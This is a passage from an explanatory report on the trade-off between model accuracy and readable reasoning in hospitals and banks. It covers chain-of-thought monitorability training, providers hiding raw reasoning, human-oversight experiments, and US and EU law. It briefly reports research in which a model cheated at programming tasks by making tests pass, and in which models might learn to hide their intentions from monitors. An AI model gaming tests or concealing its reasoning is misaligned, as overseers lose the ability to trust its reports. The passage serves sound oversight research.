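Further training may restore part of what is lost when a model's reasoning is shortened too far. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) first trained GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, to be brief by penalising its longer answers to questions it got right on every attempt. They then trained it again to make its reasoning more informative about its answers.

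In the second stage, the model makes several attempts at each question. The program scores each attempt by asking how much more likely its answer is after its own reasoning than after the reasoning of a typical attempt at the same question:

score = (1 / length of answer) × log [ P(answer | question, own reasoning) / average of P(answer | question, reasoning) over all attempts ]

Suppose there are four attempts and the answer is one token long. The answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the score is log(0.8 / 0.35), or 0.83. If the answer had a probability of 0.8 after all four, the score would be log 1, or 0, because reading its own reasoning would make the answer no easier to predict than reading any of the others.

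Raising the average score could leave the worst reasoning as uninformative as before. The program therefore ignores differences among the best quarter of attempts and concentrates on the rest. It also limits how much the model's answers can differ from the original model's when both follow the same reasoning. Otherwise the model could raise its score by using ordinary words with meanings that no reader would know.

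Another language model rated the reasoning for legibility and coverage, the two measures that Emmons and colleagues introduced, and the researchers combined the ratings into a monitorability score out of 4. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, shortening lowered the average from 3.794 to 3.480. The second stage recovered 56.3% of that loss while keeping 80.2% of the saving in tokens. The results were weaker on general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and competition mathematics (AIME), which the model had not practised in either stage:

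| | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original model | 50.4% | 78.6% | 77.9% |
| Accuracy after shortening | 44.3% | 75.5% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy after the second stage | 46.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% |
| Lost monitorability recovered | 56.3% | 42.4% | 23.6% |
| Token savings kept | 80.2% | 82.2% | 72.5% |

A loss of 19 points on AIME is large, even on only 60 problems, though Anwar and colleagues describe the effect of shortening on accuracy as slightly negative. Accuracy and monitorability fell together in this model and partly recovered together, so the developer was trading both for cheaper answers. A buyer who chose the original model would pay for the extra tokens but get more accurate answers and clearer reasoning.

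For example, on one general knowledge question, the shortened model chose the right option out of ten and called the others false without discussing them. After the second stage, it picked the same answer but went through the options and gave brief reasons for rejecting several, so a reader had more to check.

The model could have earned a high score by copying its answer into its reasoning, but the ratings hardly changed when the researchers deleted such copies. A stronger objection is that much of the recovery may come from longer text. When the researchers rewarded the model only for writing more, the results after shortening were competitive with those of the new method. In a related test, the median length was 681 tokens originally, 230 after shortening and 311 after the second stage. The ratings also do not measure whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

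### What customers are allowed to read

All of these experiments used open models, whose full reasoning the researchers could read. The leading commercial providers show their customers much less.

According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, customers never receive Claude's raw chain of thought. They can ask for a summary written by a different model, but current models don't return one by default. Customers pay for the full reasoning either way. Each response also includes an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which a bank could store but not read. Several current models may refuse requests to repeat their internal reasoning in the answer.

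Customers once had wider access to models' full reasoning. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning, and that those who needed the same from Claude 4 models could contact the sales team.

According to its guide from mid-2026, OpenAI also does not expose raw reasoning and provides a summary only if customers ask for one. Customers may first have to verify their organisation to get summaries for the latest models. Google's *Gemini thinking* also describes summaries of the model's raw thoughts that customers can switch on.

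The companies give safety as the reason for showing customers a summary instead of the full reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* mentions it in a single phrase, and Anthropic refers to preventing misuse. Baker and colleagues explain the problem in more detail. A model asked about a dangerous chemical may go through harmful details in its reasoning before it refuses. If customers could see this, the developer would have to train the reasoning to look acceptable, and the model might learn to hide its intentions. Showing a summary lets the developer avoid that training. The policy protects the developer's ability to monitor the model but reduces the customer's.

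For oversight in a hospital, a summary is a weaker basis than the full chain of thought. Suppose a model relies on a referring doctor's mistaken guess, and only one clause of a long chain of thought shows this. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but the summarising model may still omit that clause. If the summary doesn't mention the guess, the hospital cannot tell whether the original model or the summarising model left it out. Legibility ratings of summaries would also be misleading, because they would mostly measure how well the summarising model writes.

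In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the developer JD42 reported that one type of summary had also started to come back empty. This is a single complaint, but a bank that needs a record of every decision should check that none are missing.

An organisation that needs the full reasoning text can run an open model on its own computers. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks companies that host its open models to return the raw reasoning by default, and adds that its own hosted models do not offer this. With an open model, a hospital could also build probes or pay for further training like that of Anwar and colleagues. It may lose accuracy by giving up a stronger hosted model, and it can measure the loss by running both models on the same past cases.

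The hospital could also use the open model to estimate what summaries leave out. It would add misleading remarks to old cases, have another model summarise the open model's reasoning, and have a monitor read the summaries and then the full text. If the remarks influenced the model in 100 cases, and the monitor detected this in 80 from the full text but only 50 from the summaries, summarising would have hidden 30. A commercial provider's summaries might hide more or less, and only the provider could check.

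## Whether overseers catch more errors when they see the reasoning

Accepting lower accuracy in exchange for readable reasoning is worthwhile only if overseers catch a larger share of errors when they can see that reasoning. In most experiments that measured this, the share rose little or not at all.

### Visible and hidden formulas for apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model. Some could see the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price. Both groups got the same predictions, so any difference in their behaviour came from whether they could see the weights.

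One apartment had three bathrooms but only one bedroom. The model priced it far too high, because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and ignored the shortage of bedrooms. People who saw the model's weights had the information to work this out, yet in the first experiment they stayed closer to the wrong price than people who didn't see them. The second experiment, which used prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

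Seeing the weights did help people predict the model's output, but only when the model used just two features. So people can understand a model better without getting better at catching its mistakes. *Why not both?* (2023) also found that explanations improved participants' understanding of a model but not their ability to detect its wrong predictions.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In their third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights no longer did worse. In the fourth, some participants got a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who saw the weights did worse without the message, but with it there was no significant difference. Even then, seeing the weights did not help people catch the error.

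The participants were not property experts, and each experiment had only two unusual apartments. A doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous might react differently if a model gave it a strange weight. Still, a hospital could cheaply test both remedies by having doctors record their own judgement first and by alerting them to unusual patients.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 American hospital clinicians. Each read short case descriptions with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the patient's breathing failure. The clinicians saw predictions from a standard model for some cases and from a deliberately biased one for others. Randomly chosen clinicians also got explanations based on the X-ray image.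 Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 lost points, and chance could account for that. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial does not rule out a useful benefit, but it shows that explanations did not restore the clinicians' normal accuracy.

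The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so the fault was visible. However, a highlighted area on an X-ray is much vaguer than a readable rule. Clinicians might have found it easier to challenge a scoring system that openly added points for low bone density.

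Explanations may also add little when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not significant.

### How often doctors accept wrong advice

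Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Most of these radiologists could have rated the images correctly alone, so lack of knowledge does not explain their errors.

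Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. This group's diagnostic scores were 14.0 percentage points lower than the other group's. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, so the loss might have been larger if everyone had read the advice.

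This trial measures the harm from planted errors but not the value of seeing the reasoning, because the two groups differed only in whether the advice contained errors. Other experiments varied the reasoning, but mostly used the models' own mistakes.

### Showing or hiding a language model's reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, and another saw a diagnosis with a step-by-step chain of thought.

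In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high school graduates to judge a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person saw four correct and four wrong answers. One group saw only the answers, while another also saw the full reasoning of DeepSeek R1, an open model. Participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

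*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, and compared predictions alone with predictions that came with a language model's explanation.

| Experiment | Correct answers accepted, without and with reasoning | Wrong answers rejected, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues, radiology | 81–90%, 91–94% | 69–75%, 70% |
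| Palod and colleagues, science problems | 60%, 75% | 46%, 46% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, LSAT | 63%, 89% | 28%, 48% |

The ranges for radiology depend on whether the explanation was correct. A radiologist who rejects a wrong answer could also replace it with another wrong diagnosis.

In all three experiments, people accepted more correct answers when they saw the reasoning. This has some value, since overturning a correct answer also does harm. But the share of wrong answers that people rejected rose clearly only in the LSAT experiment. This may be because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument, while a high school graduate may be unable to check a step in an advanced physics problem. Even on the LSAT, people failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

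Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists who saw the model's chain of thought were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the short answer, and concluded that reasoning helps physicians find and correct a model's errors. But both groups followed wrong advice about equally often. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its steps and 75% when it did not. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the chain of thought, but the researchers found no significant effect when they kept only cases in which the advice was equally right or wrong in every group.

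*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested biased advice more directly. It found that biased output greatly reduced the help physicians got from language models, and that adding a chain of thought did not fix this.

### When the reasoning looks convincing

Overseers might catch more errors if flawed reasoning were easier to recognize. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the answer came with sources. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants judged answers more accurately when they considered the reasoning unhelpful (66.7% correct) than when they considered it helpful (55.8%).

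Sources can also mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first on their own and then with a language model's answer and the passages it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong.

Those 23 changes were closely linked to how the citations looked. Physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the wrong answer they were shown, but in only 8 of 23 cases when at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians already persuaded by the answer may also have been more willing to call a citation supportive. Still, a passage that looks relevant may lead readers to check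 an answer less carefully, even though it is meant to help them check it.

Palod and colleagues gave people arguments both for and against each answer. Participants accepted 46.9% of wrong answers when they saw these arguments, compared with 54.2% when they saw only the answer. This is promising, but each figure is based on about 100 judgements, so the 7-point difference could easily be due to chance.

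Evidence from lending is thinner and concerns reviewers' attitudes more than what they are shown. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question an AI's recommendations. But reviewers may prefer not to see explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants decided on real $10,000 loans. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the AI's predictions but avoided explanations that could reveal that it penalised women or non-White borrowers. A bank that ties reviewers' bonuses to repayment could therefore accept a less accurate model for its reasoning, only for reviewers to leave that reasoning unread.

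### Reviewing the model before use

In all of these experiments, people reviewed one answer at a time. Reviewers can also read an entire transparent model before anyone uses it, and correct a fault such as the asthma rule for every later case.

Suppose a fault would harm 50 of a hospital's patients a year. If admitting doctors catch 30% of these errors, 35 patients still come to harm every year. Now suppose that five people read the rule before use, and each has a 30% chance of noticing the fault. If they notice things independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

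1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

Correcting the rule then protects all 50 patients, so the expected number harmed falls to about 8 a year. If the five reviewers share the same blind spots, their chance of catching the error stays near 30% and the expected number harmed is again 35. A hospital therefore gains most from reviewers with different knowledge, such as a lung specialist, a nurse and a statistician.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues provide an example of such a review, although they did not set out to study it. They saw from their model's weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they designed the apartment with three. They note that this would have been harder with an opaque model. However, seeing the same weights did not help participants judge a price.

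However, reviewers can misread a transparent model. In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, Sokol and Vogt (2023) argue that transparency is necessary for understanding but does not guarantee it. They cite research in which people looking at a decision tree tended to assume that the first question was the most important, which is not always true.

Logistic regression causes a different difficulty, because the same weight changes the risk by different amounts for different people. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a weight of 1.61, which multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by five when the input rises by one unit. That increase takes a person with a 10% risk to 36%, a rise of 26 points, and a person with a 25% risk to 62.5%, a rise of 37.5 points. In the paper's study, 36 skilled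 participants could not reliably reproduce the results of small logistic models from the weights. They did much better with an approximate version in which each weight adds a fixed number of percentage points, and this version lost little accuracy on credit data.

A reviewer does not always need the exact size of an effect. A doctor can notice that asthma lowers the predicted risk of death just by seeing whether its weight is positive or negative. A reviewer judging whether a lender's model puts too much weight on a missed payment has to calculate the size of the effect, which is harder.

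None of these studies planted faults in transparent and opaque models and counted how many each team of reviewers found. The evidence for reviewing models is mainly individual discoveries, such as the asthma rule and the doubtful rules in the kidney audit. These cases show that reviewers sometimes find serious faults, but not what share of them they find.

Nobody can read a language model's rule in this way. The nearest equivalent is to read the model's chain of thought for many past cases and look for a repeated fault, such as deferring to the referring doctor. The developer could then change the model's instructions or training. This would have some of the same advantage, because one discovery could protect later patients, but reviewers could miss any influence that the chain of thought leaves out.

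### Letting software read the reasoning

Software can read every chain of thought in full, which a busy doctor cannot do. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested a language model as the overseer of another model that sometimes cheated at programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The overseer caught 60% of cases of two common kinds of cheating when it saw only the other model's actions, and 95% when it could also read the chain of thought. This increase of 35 percentage points is larger than any in the experiments with people.

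The task suited the monitor because the model often wrote down its plan to cheat. A model that makes an honest mistake about a diagnosis writes no such plan, and a fluent argument can mislead software as well as people. In the code security test by Li and colleagues, a jury of language models that read the reasoning did worse than always answering "correct". Software has a better record of finding stated intentions or influences than of finding mistaken judgements. These experiments did not have people and software review the same errors, so they do not show which is better at a hospital's or bank's own task.

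*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average of three other language models. Their scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Because these physicians saw both the accuracy figure and the ratings, the trial cannot separate the effects of the two.

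Other models can rate a recommendation without seeing how the first model reached it, so a hospital could use their ratings to check an accurate model whose reasoning is hidden. To justify lower accuracy, readable reasoning therefore has to help overseers catch more errors than those ratings would.

### Whether validated accuracy should come first

Several writers on medical ethics and AI argue that doctors should ask for proof that a model works before they ask for an explanation of its outputs. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex John London (2019) points out that medicine already relies on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible explanation is weaker evidence than a careful test of results. On this view, a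 hospital that rejects the more accurate model because it is opaque may harm patients to gain an explanation of little value.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, focus on explanations added to opaque models. A heat map may highlight part of a lung without showing what the model detected there. The doctor has to guess, and may assume the model detected what a doctor would have seen. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough validation, including tests at other hospitals, and oppose making explanations a requirement for clinical use.

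In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma argue that people can justifiably trust an opaque model if it reliably gives correct results. Evidence of reliability includes technical checks, expert knowledge and a record of past successes and failures. They add that a doctor can't choose a treatment from a reliable result alone, because the choice also depends on the patient's values.

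The main reply is that validation cannot reveal a fault that doesn't show up in the test data, and the asthma rule's fault didn't show up in the inpatient records. Defenders of accuracy can fairly answer that the team should have tested the model on patients treated at home. But someone has to suspect a danger before designing a safe test for it, and a readable rule can raise that suspicion.

Even a trial in the right setting can miss a fault that affects few people. Suppose 1% of patients have a certain condition, and a model's advice raises their risk of death from 5% to 15%. If 2,000 patients in a trial followed the advice, about 20 would have the condition, and the advice would cause two additional deaths on average, too few to distinguish from chance. A specialist who read the model's rule might notice the problem quickly.

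The experiments support putting accuracy first when explanations are meant for clinicians at the bedside. Clinicians who saw explanations of a biased model still made many more mistakes than they would have made without the model, and a chain of thought has not reliably helped people reject wrong answers. A hospital should not accept a less accurate model just because it expects doctors to catch the extra errors by reading the model's explanations.

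But these results do not make an opaque model safe. If doctors often follow wrong advice, faults in any model are likely to reach patients, so it is more important to find them before use. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers troubleshoot and audit a model, so the two sides disagree less about reviewing models than about reviewing individual answers. The experiments do not show whether reading a transparent model uncovers faults that good validation misses. Researchers could test this by planting the same faults in a transparent and an opaque model, giving two teams equal time and validation data, and counting the faults each team finds.

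## What the law requires and what patients and the public would trade

The law may limit a lender's or hospital's choice between an accurate opaque model and one that people can check. The main American and European rules require some organisations to explain their decisions, which affects the cost of using each kind of model. The rules do not ban opaque models outright or specify how much accuracy an explanation is worth.

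### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to tell applicants why they were refused credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, sets out the details in Regulation B. A lender can't just tell an applicant that their score was too low. The bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal factor, even one whose link to repayment would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car.

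The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

Lenders may select the reasons in several ways. One method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and another uses the average among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. Here is a hypothetical applicant scored by an additive model:

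| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 18 | 30 | 12 | 33 | 15 |
| Share of credit limit used | 12 | 22 | 10 | 30 | 18 |
| Length of credit history | 12 | 14 | 2 | 15 | 3 |

The first method ranks missed payments first, while the second ranks credit use first. So even a fully readable model leaves some choice about which reason to list first, though a notice listing two reasons would name the same two factors with either method.

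A boosted tree ensemble has no separate points for each factor, so the lender has to estimate each factor's contribution with a method such as SHAP. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) warned that these methods only approximate the model. It said that lenders had to be able to validate the approximation, which might be impossible for less interpretable models, and that they could not use a lack of understanding of their own technology as a defense.

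The CFPB (2025) withdrew many of its guidance documents in May 2025. The NCLC legal library's page on the warning, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), lists the warning among those withdrawn. The withdrawal removed the agency's interpretation, but the Act, the regulation and the commentary still require accurate reasons.

The agency amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. One removes the "effects test", under which a lender could break the rules with a neutral-looking policy that disadvantaged a protected group much more than others. Regulation B now gives lenders less reason to check a model for such effects, whether or not they can follow its reasoning.

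The duty to give reasons sets a minimum standard for the explanation but not for the model. It also gives a transparent model a cost advantage, because the lender can read the reasons directly from the score. That saving may be small compared with the cost of lower accuracy. If validating an opaque model's explanations cost $500,000 a year, a lender with a million applications a year would pay 50 cents per application. In the earlier lending example, the transparent model's lower accuracy cost $3.50 per application.

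The commentary also covers lenders that combine a score with a loan officer's judgement. The reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score is inconclusive and an officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both stages. A lender could apply the same principle to a hybrid model by recording whether the rules or the opaque part decided each refusal.

### Guidance for banks

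American bank supervisors used to rely on 2011 guidance about model risk, meaning the losses that wrong or misused models can cause. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other federal agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

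The guidance covers checking that a model's design makes sense and comparing its predictions with what happened. A bank can check the design of a readable model more easily, but the guidance also allows opaque models. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, so it doesn't cover how much of a language model's reasoning a bank should keep or review when using one to assess loan applications. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI. A bank must still give reasons for any refusal, whatever technology it used.

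A bank that uses a model to set its own capital requirement has less freedom. The Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that advises financial supervisors, considered such cases in *Managing explanations* (2025). The paper points out that current methods of explaining complex models have serious limitations, so a strict requirement to explain every model could keep banks from using the best ones. It suggests that supervisors accept less explainability in return for better performance, provided the bank assesses the risks and adds safeguards.

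For capital models, the institute suggests limiting complex models to certain kinds of lending or applying an output floor, which is a minimum capital requirement that holds even if the model's estimate is lower. If the standard method requires 100 million in capital and the floor is 90%, a model that estimates 83 million would save the bank 10 million instead of 17 million. The floor limits the damage from a wrong model without anyone having to examine how the model works, but it also reduces the capital a bank can save with an accurate one. The paper advises supervisors and does not bind banks.

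### Software whose recommendations doctors can review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device. Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from ordinary medical information and support the professional's decision without directing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

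The last condition favors readable models less than it appears to, because the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets it loosely. The agency recommends a plain-language description of the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also recommends that the software point out missing or unusual information about the patient. The FDA says that seeing how the logic applied to a patient will help the doctor, but it lists machine learning among the acceptable methods and does not require a readable rule. An opaque model with good documentation could in principle qualify, though the maker of a short scoring system would find it easier to show how the system reached a recommendation.

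The exemption lowers the cost of some checkable software, because the maker avoids the FDA's requirements for devices. But many models don't qualify, however readable they are. Mirai and AsymMirai are both excluded because they analyse mammograms, even though a radiologist can see where AsymMirai found its largest difference.

The FDA also excludes software for urgent decisions, because it does not think a doctor has time to review a recommendation properly. It would not enforce its device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the agency has still not defined when a decision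 is time-critical. The FDA therefore might or might not exclude a model that helps an emergency doctor decide whether to admit a pneumonia patient, however readable the model is.

The FDA excludes urgent decisions from the exemption because it expects automation bias to get worse when people are short of time, but the earlier experiments suggest that doctors often accept wrong advice in less urgent conditions too. A hospital should not assume that exempt software is safe just because its doctors can review it. Exempt software also avoids the FDA's device review, so the hospital has more reason to test the software's accuracy itself.

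### The European right to an explanation

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that scores people's creditworthiness, had rated her too low. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached the score, it gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling.

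The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. An expert for the Austrian court thought this meant giving the woman in the case the mathematical formula, her value on every factor and a list of other scores for comparison. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled instead that people have a right to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The company must give this explanation even if its system is complex.

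Publishing a transparent model's weights may therefore not be enough, and an opaque model may pass if the company can explain its result well. The court suggested it could be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. For example, a lender might refuse applicants whose risk of default is above 9.1% and estimate one applicant's risk at 12%. If it runs the model again with one fewer missed payment and gets 8%, it can truthfully tell the applicant that the missed payment made the difference. This works as easily with boosted trees as with logistic regression.

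Such an explanation gives one change that would have altered the decision on one application. Paying off a credit card might also have been enough, and the lender chooses which change to mention. It could tell every applicant about missed payments and never mention the postcode. A reviewer with a readable model can see all the factors, and so can check whether the lender's choice was fair.

The ruling is harder to comply with when a bank uses a language model. The bank could show an applicant the model's chain of thought, but the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The bank could instead change facts in the application, run each version several times and see whether the answer changes.

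Companies also can't refuse an explanation just by calling their model a trade secret. If they think the information is protected, they must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

The GDPR right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the court widened this in 2023, so a credit score now counts as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. A doctor's decision that uses a risk score as one consideration among several is probably not covered. Where the right applies, it sets a minimum for the explanation and leaves the choice of model open.

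### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to regulating the model itself. As passed, it requires the makers of systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias and override it. The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy. It therefore sets minimums for both accuracy and oversight, but leaves open how much of one to trade for the other once a system meets both.

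In July 2026 the European Union postponed these duties, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Kind of high-risk system | Example | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III | Scoring people's creditworthiness | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws listed in Annex I | Many medical devices that contain AI | 2 August 2028 |

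A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the duties until its maker significantly changes its design, and so are later copies of the same model. A bank could therefore buy an opaque credit model in 2027 and keep using it. If the maker rebuilt that model in 2029 to make it readable, all the duties might then apply, which is an unfortunate reason not to rebuild it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

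The final duties for medical devices are also uncertain. The European Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements where product safety law already gives equal protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify which. The July amendments also let organisations process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to look for bias. This makes it easier to compare outcomes between groups, which works equally well as a check on an opaque model.

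The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) gives people harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, it can cover decisions that are not fully automated, such as one made by a loan officer who follows a score. It applies to most uses in Annex III but not to medical devices that are high-risk only because of Annex I.

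The start date for this right remained 2 August 2026, but it is doubtful that the right will have practical force before December 2027, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until then. A bank preparing for the right has a reason to prefer a model whose role in a decision it can describe. However, the right concerns the decision and does not require the bank to disclose or simplify the model's full rule.

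### Banning complex models or choosing what to explain

A regulator could go further and allow only models that it can read in full. In *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), the economists Blattner, Nelson and Spiess analyze when this would be a mistake. In their setup, a lender chooses a model to predict default. The regulator also wants good predictions, but its interests partly differ from the lender's. For example, it may care more about how refusals are distributed across racial groups. The regulator can absorb only limited information about the model, so it can fully understand a simple one but sees only a summary of a complex one.

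The regulator can ban complex models, leave the lender unrestricted, or require an explanation that the regulator specifies. A ban removes the lender's opportunity to hide anything but makes predictions worse. Suppose an ideal model would be worth 100 to the regulator and the best readable model is worth 94. The next table gives invented values for two cases, in which an unrestricted lender's self-interest reduces the value to the regulator by 4 and by 10.

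| What the regulator requires | Self-interest costs 4 | Self-interest costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A fully readable model | 94 | 94 |
| Nothing | 96 | 90 |
| A general explanation that prevents a fifth of the cost | 96.8 | 92 |
| A targeted explanation that prevents three quarters | 99 | 97.5 |

When the conflict is mild, even leaving the lender alone is better than a ban. When it is serious, a ban is better than a general explanation but worse than a targeted explanation.

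General explanations do badly because they describe how a model behaves on average. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, and 500 belong to a minority. If it wrongly refuses an extra 100 minority applicants, that is a fifth of the group but only 1% of all applicants. A summary designed to reproduce most of the model's predictions can leave out those refusals and still look accurate. An explanation that compares refusals between the groups would reveal them. Blattner and colleagues also tested this on consumer lending data, and found that complex models with explanations suited to the problem did better than simple transparent ones. In their main applications, both the lender and the regulator preferred the complex models with these explanations.

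The argument assumes that the best model is complex enough that a readable one would be meaningfully less accurate, which is often untrue for tabular data. It also assumes that the lender's interests are not too far from the regulator's, and that the regulator receives a truthful explanation and can act on it.

For hospitals and banks, the most important assumption is that the regulator knows which problem to look for. If it asked for a comparison between racial groups and the real problem was something else, the targeted explanation would prevent none of the cost, and in the second case its value would fall to 90, below that of a ban. The pneumonia team had no reason to ask how their neural network treated asthma until a readable model showed them the pattern. The model of Blattner and colleagues is therefore a good argument against banning complex models to prevent a known abuse, but a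 much weaker one when it comes to flaws that nobody has thought of.

### What people choose when accuracy and explanation conflict

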